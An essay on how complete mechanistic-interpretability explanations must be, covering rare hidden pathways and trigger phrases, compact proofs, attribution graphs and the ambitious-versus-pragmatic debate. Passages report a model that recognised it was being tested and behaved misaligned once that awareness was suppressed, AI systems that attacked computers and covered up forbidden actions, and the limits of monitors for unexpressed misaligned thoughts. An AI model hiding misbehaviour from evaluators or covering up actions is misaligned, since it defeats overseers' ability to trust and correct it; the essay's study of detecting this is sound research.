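Philosophers of science have long argued about whether implementation detail improves an explanation, mostly with examples from biology. Kaplan wrote in 2011 that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model of a mechanism explains more. In "Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms" (2013), Levy and Bechtel objected that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, because it isolates the organisation that produces the behaviour.

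One example is the feedforward loop, a pattern found in many gene networks. Gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when X and Y are both active. If a signal to X is brief, it ends before enough of Y's product has built up, so Z responds only to signals that last. This explanation holds for any genes with this arrangement. The chemistry of a particular gene would help explain how long a signal has to last, but not why brief signals fail.

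Craver and Kaplan replied in "Are More Details Better?" (2020) that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that they had never meant that every detail does. In their view, relevance depends on the contrast one wants to explain. A complete explanation of why one thing happened rather than another contains all and only the factors that make a difference between the two.

Specifying the question removes much of the disagreement over what an explanation can leave out. If the question is why a model produced "are" rather than "is", the subject's number is relevant, but the layer that represents it usually isn't. If the question is why removing a head hurts one model's performance and not another's, a description that omits backup heads fails. Disagreement remains about factors that make a small difference. Craver and Kaplan would count leaving them out as a loss of completeness, even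 if it makes the explanation easier to use, while Levy and Bechtel put more value on the general pattern that remains.

Craver and Kaplan's version has a practical advantage for neural networks because researchers can test it. They can vary an omitted detail while holding the intermediate quantities fixed. If the contrast they want to explain doesn't change, they were right to leave that detail out.

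### How a high average can hide a second mechanism

Suppose a model handles 99 per cent of inputs by the mechanism that a researcher has described, and the remaining 1 per cent by another pathway. The account scores 99 per cent even if it is wrong about every one of the remaining inputs. If the researcher tests 100 inputs at random, the chance that none of them uses the second pathway is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

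More than a third of such studies would therefore report a perfect score. In general, if a share $\epsilon$ of inputs uses another pathway, the probability that $n$ random tests all miss it is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. It takes about $3/\epsilon$ tests to bring this probability below 5 per cent.

| Share of inputs that use another pathway | Chance that 100 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
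|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | About 3 million |

These figures assume that every test on an affected input fails. In practice, the second pathway will sometimes give the output the account predicts, so researchers would need more tests.

The figures also apply only to inputs like those in the sample. If some unusual phrase triggers the second pathway, a person who knows the phrase can trigger the pathway every time, however rare the phrase is in ordinary text. For a researcher who suspects a particular trigger, a few dozen prompts that contain it would be a much better test than thousands of random inputs.

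### Why presence is easier to show than absence

To show that a mechanism is present, a researcher needs some inputs on which changing an intermediate quantity changes the output in the predicted way. In the example of a network that adds three digits, neurons that the network ignores would pass a random interchange test 6.7 per cent of the time. They would pass five independent tests in a row with probability

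$$0.067^5 \approx 0.0000014$$

or about one in 740,000. So five successes are enough to rule out luck, whereas it takes 299 tests to have a good chance of noticing a second pathway that handles one input in a hundred. The five successes don't rule out every other explanation, and they support the claim only for inputs like those tested.

The claim that no other mechanism is at work is harder to establish because it concerns every input and every part of the network. GPT-2 small has 118 attention heads outside the indirect object circuit. A researcher could remove each one in turn and see no effect, but because of self-repair, two heads might matter only when both are missing. There are 6,903 pairs to try, and about $3 \times 10^{35}$ combinations of all sizes, which is too many to test even on one prompt.

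Researchers don't have to find every other mechanism if they can show that, together, the others could never change the output by enough to matter. For instance, if the right answer leads by 3 logits and everything outside the account can shift that lead by at most 1, the right answer stays ahead whatever those other parts do.

### Proofs that cover every input

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned this idea into a method in "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2024). They trained very small transformers, with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest number in a short list. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and return a proven lower bound on its accuracy.

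The simplest proof that the network finds the largest number in a list runs it on every possible list. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, that is $64^4$, or about 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof uses the explanation that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. To prove that the network answers 50 whenever 50 is the largest number, we only need to check the smaller numbers that would draw the most attention away from 50. If the network is right with those numbers, it is right on every other list whose largest number is 50, so we don't need to run the rest.

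When we can't use the explanation to prove that the network is right about a group of inputs, we count them all as errors. If the network is right 99.9 per cent of the time but the proof guarantees only 80 per cent, the 19.9-point gap measures what the explanation doesn't cover, including any loose steps in the reasoning. The length of the proof also matters, because a brute-force proof leaves no gap without explaining anything.

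Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on networks from 151 random seeds, with four list lengths. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave higher guarantees. The strategies also transferred across seeds. This is unusually direct evidence that a mechanism recurs, since a strategy that relies on a mechanism should give a poor guarantee for a network that doesn't use it. The guarantee must still be calculated for each network, because it depends on the network's weights.

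The main obstacle was noise, the small irregular differences between the weights and the tidy structure in the explanation. A proof must allow for the worst case of each difference. If ten parts can each be wrong by up to 0.1, the proof must allow for a total error of 1.0. If the errors were independent and spread evenly between -0.1 and 0.1, the total would typically be about 0.18. A network with a margin of 0.5 would then almost always be right, but the proof couldn't establish that. The problem grows with every layer, which is a good reason to doubt that this method in its present form will work on a large language model.

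Later work extended the method to slightly harder networks. "Modular addition without black-boxes" describes the MLP layer in a pizza-type network as approximating an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. This makes it possible to bound the layer's behaviour without listing its output for every input.

Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the dispute about networks that combine rearrangements of five items. With their own explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, using a proof that ran three times faster than brute force. Neither the matrix account nor the coset account alone gave them a useful guarantee. Both accounts may describe something real in these networks, but as stated they leave out too much to prove that the networks get the right answers. For the other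 55 per cent of networks, a low guarantee could mean a different mechanism or only a loose proof.

### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

In 2025, Anthropic introduced a method that works on much larger models and gives up the guarantee. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described it in "Circuit Tracing", and it is the method behind the account of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It produces an attribution graph for one prompt at a time:

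1. Train a dictionary of features that reconstructs the outputs of the model's MLP layers.
2. Run the model on the prompt, then substitute the features for the MLP layers. Keep every head's attention pattern as it was in the original run.
3. At each layer and position, add whatever the reconstruction missed. This addition is called an error node.
4. Draw an edge wherever one node directly affects another, and delete the nodes that contribute little to the answer.

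The error nodes make the output match the original model's exactly, however bad the features are, so the match is not evidence that the graph is correct. Without the error nodes, the best dictionary tested for an 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced them. They therefore show which parts of an explanation are incomplete. If a feature for "the sum ends in 5" gets an influence of 0.8 from other features and 0.4 from error nodes, a third of the influence on it is unexplained. A figure for each feature is more useful than one score for the whole graph, although a small error can still contain the information that decides the answer.

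"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples come from that quarter. Simple processes are probably easier to trace, in which case the examples make the model look simpler than it is. The paper also warns that even a successful graph captures only a small part of what the model is doing. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the original graphs couldn't explain why a head attends where it does. Anthropic's researchers began to address this limitation later in 2025.

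These graphs therefore have all three kinds of gap. They cover only some prompts, explain only some of the influence on the answer, and leave out part of the implementation. Anthropic's researchers deserve credit for measuring the first two gaps, because few of the circuit studies described earlier report how often their method failed.

### Is complete understanding possible?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to close such gaps. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field should still aim to understand networks fully. Gao gives two main reasons. First, looking inside a model could distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same outward behaviour, such as whether or not the model is scheming against its developers. Second, future systems will probably differ a lot from present ones, and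 someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

Gao compares this to fixing software. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess at the fault, or use a debugger and find several wrong assumptions at once.

Gao also points to progress in the team's weight-sparse models, where about half a dozen attention channels and neurons explain behaviours roughly as complex as indirect object identification. The GPT-2 circuit for that task needs more than two dozen whole heads of 64 channels each. The team also tested its circuits more strictly, by replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training data. Averages over only the task's own prompts can preserve information that those prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next. But Gao acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in these models are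 much harder to interpret than the ones in the circuits, and says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of.

A commenter on Gao's essay argues that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which takes all of the model's detail. One could settle for a good argument instead of a proof, but the commenter thinks that self-repair and negative heads make even this hard in practice. This is a serious objection to relying on full understanding for guarantees. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with a debugger, since programmers regularly find faults in software they don't fully understand.

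Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott reject the whole programme of mechanistic interpretability in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" (2025). They mainly argue that a large model can take up a terabyte, and that it may be impossible to compress that into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Scientists don't usually explain weather or minds by tracing every part, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect neural networks to be different. They also review methods that attracted interest and then disappointed, including sparse autoencoders and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a classification. They would rather start from the top, by finding and controlling a model's representations of broad concepts such as honesty.

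Their argument about size is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model at once. It doesn't show that individual processes are too complex to describe. The rule that induction heads follow can be stated in one sentence, and it holds in models of very different sizes. Their own proposal also depends on intermediate quantities that researchers can find and change, so it is similar to the study of mid-level mechanisms. Both also have difficulty showing that nothing else is involved. Finding a direction that makes a model more honest, for example, doesn't rule out other influences on its honesty.

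The argument from past disappointments is harder to answer. One of the largest interpretability teams changed direction partly because of a similar record.

### Judging an explanation by its uses

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) explains why their team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can attempt today and which should track the real goal. It also recommends trying simple methods first and adding complexity only when those fail.

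Their main example is from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers there subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little of what else was going on in the model.

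A partial explanation was enough here because the researchers only needed to show that the tests had missed some bad behaviour, and a few clear cases would have established that. The 8 per cent figure is less reliable as an estimate of how often the model misbehaves. The subtraction removed only part of the awareness, and the Google DeepMind team points out that it is hard to distinguish the effect of removing awareness from a side effect of the intervention.

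The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is also a reason to be wary of measuring the remainder by a single number. They spent much of 2024 on these dictionaries and found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but they didn't know what a given amount of error meant or how small it had to be. They learned more from trying to use the dictionaries. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few dictionary features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly didn't. The dictionaries were useful, though, for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

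Critics worry about which research this way of judging work will favor. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to compete with methods that never look inside the model, the work that survives will be whatever outperformed those methods, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. A comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be used, and that asking for results within ten years may steer people away from such discoveries.

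The first worry has less force when the task itself requires understanding the model. In one task the DeepMind team recommends, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. Another is to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop an unwanted behaviour. Success on either would be decent evidence for an account of the model. Winning a contest to steer a model's behaviour would be weaker evidence, because an intervention can work for reasons nobody has identified. The team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but sees it as one bet among several and would judge it by results too.

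Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly at breaking models down into components and fully understanding how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, and to describing what models do at several levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing the steps. Another reason is the need to explain why AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

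Lindsey describes two main tasks that need very different amounts of understanding: explaining a past incident and monitoring for misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't express. To explain an incident, researchers have to find what caused the behaviour on a known set of inputs. They can form a hypothesis, change the suspected cause and rerun the case. Monitoring is harder because the useful result is often that there are no misaligned thoughts. The absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the monitor would have caught such a thought had there been one, and the thoughts it has caught before aren't enough to establish that.

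Wiblin defends partial understanding in the introduction to a July 2025 interview with Nanda, writing that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help, as long as other techniques fill the gaps. Suppose a monitor can detect nine concepts in ten, and catches each of those 90 per cent of the time. If a dangerous concept is one the monitor can detect and the misses are independent, the model has only one chance in a thousand of using it three times without an alarm. If it is the concept the monitor can't detect, the monitor will miss it every time. The monitor's value therefore depends mostly on whether its failures are random, which an average detection rate can't show. Other techniques are needed to catch the concepts it always misses.

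### The 2026 dispute over readable neurons

All these positions assume that networks are hard to read. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this is largely a mistake. He was one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, and he now rejects two of its best-known examples. He thinks the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape they share. He also thinks the car feature that seemed to be spread over dog neurons was never hidden there, because no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons.

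As an alternative to superposition, Cammarata proposes that neurons start with one meaning and gain related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's strong positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of these have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

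If this is right, researchers can study a network's own parts without first training a dictionary to untangle them. Cammarata adds that understanding each neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, so the work should get easier as it goes on. A complete account would then be much closer than Hendrycks and Hiscott suppose.

An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but it used a different model and measure, so comparing that figure with the new one doesn't show how much neurons have changed. He says the new figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job, and that readers shouldn't rely on it too heavily. Researchers may also find a common theme after the fact, since a person who looks for long enough can probably connect most pairs of things. A good check on the V-shape neuron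 would be to show it V shapes that are neither cats nor cars.

Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They report four main results:

- Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.
- Most neurons had one computational role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
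- Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell texts that activate it from random texts with 95 per cent accuracy.
- Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that it was possible to undo.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, so they were studying parts of a process, not just cataloguing meanings. They could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if their descriptions of the neurons only sounded right. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

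But the results are averages, and they mostly concern strong activations. Suppose the model's loss is normally 2 nats per token, so a 2.9 per cent rise is 0.058 nats. If the rise is spread evenly, each correct token becomes about 6 per cent less likely, which hardly matters. If it all falls on one token in a hundred, the correct token becomes about 330 times less likely there. The weak activations could then be essential for some text even though they are unimportant for most of it.

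The detection score also depends on which passages the judging model has to tell apart. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge misclassifies 5 per cent of active passages and 5 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 active ones, but also 4,995 others, so fewer than 2 per cent of its positive answers would be right. Random passages are also an easy comparison, since most of them have nothing to do with the neuron's subject.

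Even when most neurons are understood, larger mechanisms are likely to include some that are not. If 3 per cent of neurons are not understood, and these are scattered at random, a mechanism that uses 40 neurons has about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The gap may be harmless if those neurons contribute little to the mechanism, but this needs to be checked.

Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* welcomes Cammarata's work but acknowledges that he may be right about his findings and wrong about what they mean. It also cites Olah's remark that much of what happens in networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". The readable neurons are evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view, at least for strong activations on ordinary text.

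testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the question of which prompts the results cover. Elhage and colleagues wanted to reverse-engineer transformers partly because the models keep producing harmful behaviour that nobody expected, sometimes years after training. Behaviour of that kind is likely to come from unusual prompts, where a description written from ordinary text has had the least testing. Researchers could address this by writing each neuron's description from ordinary text, fixing it in advance, and then using it to predict the neuron's activity on prompts that are known to produce strange behaviour, with the weak activations included.
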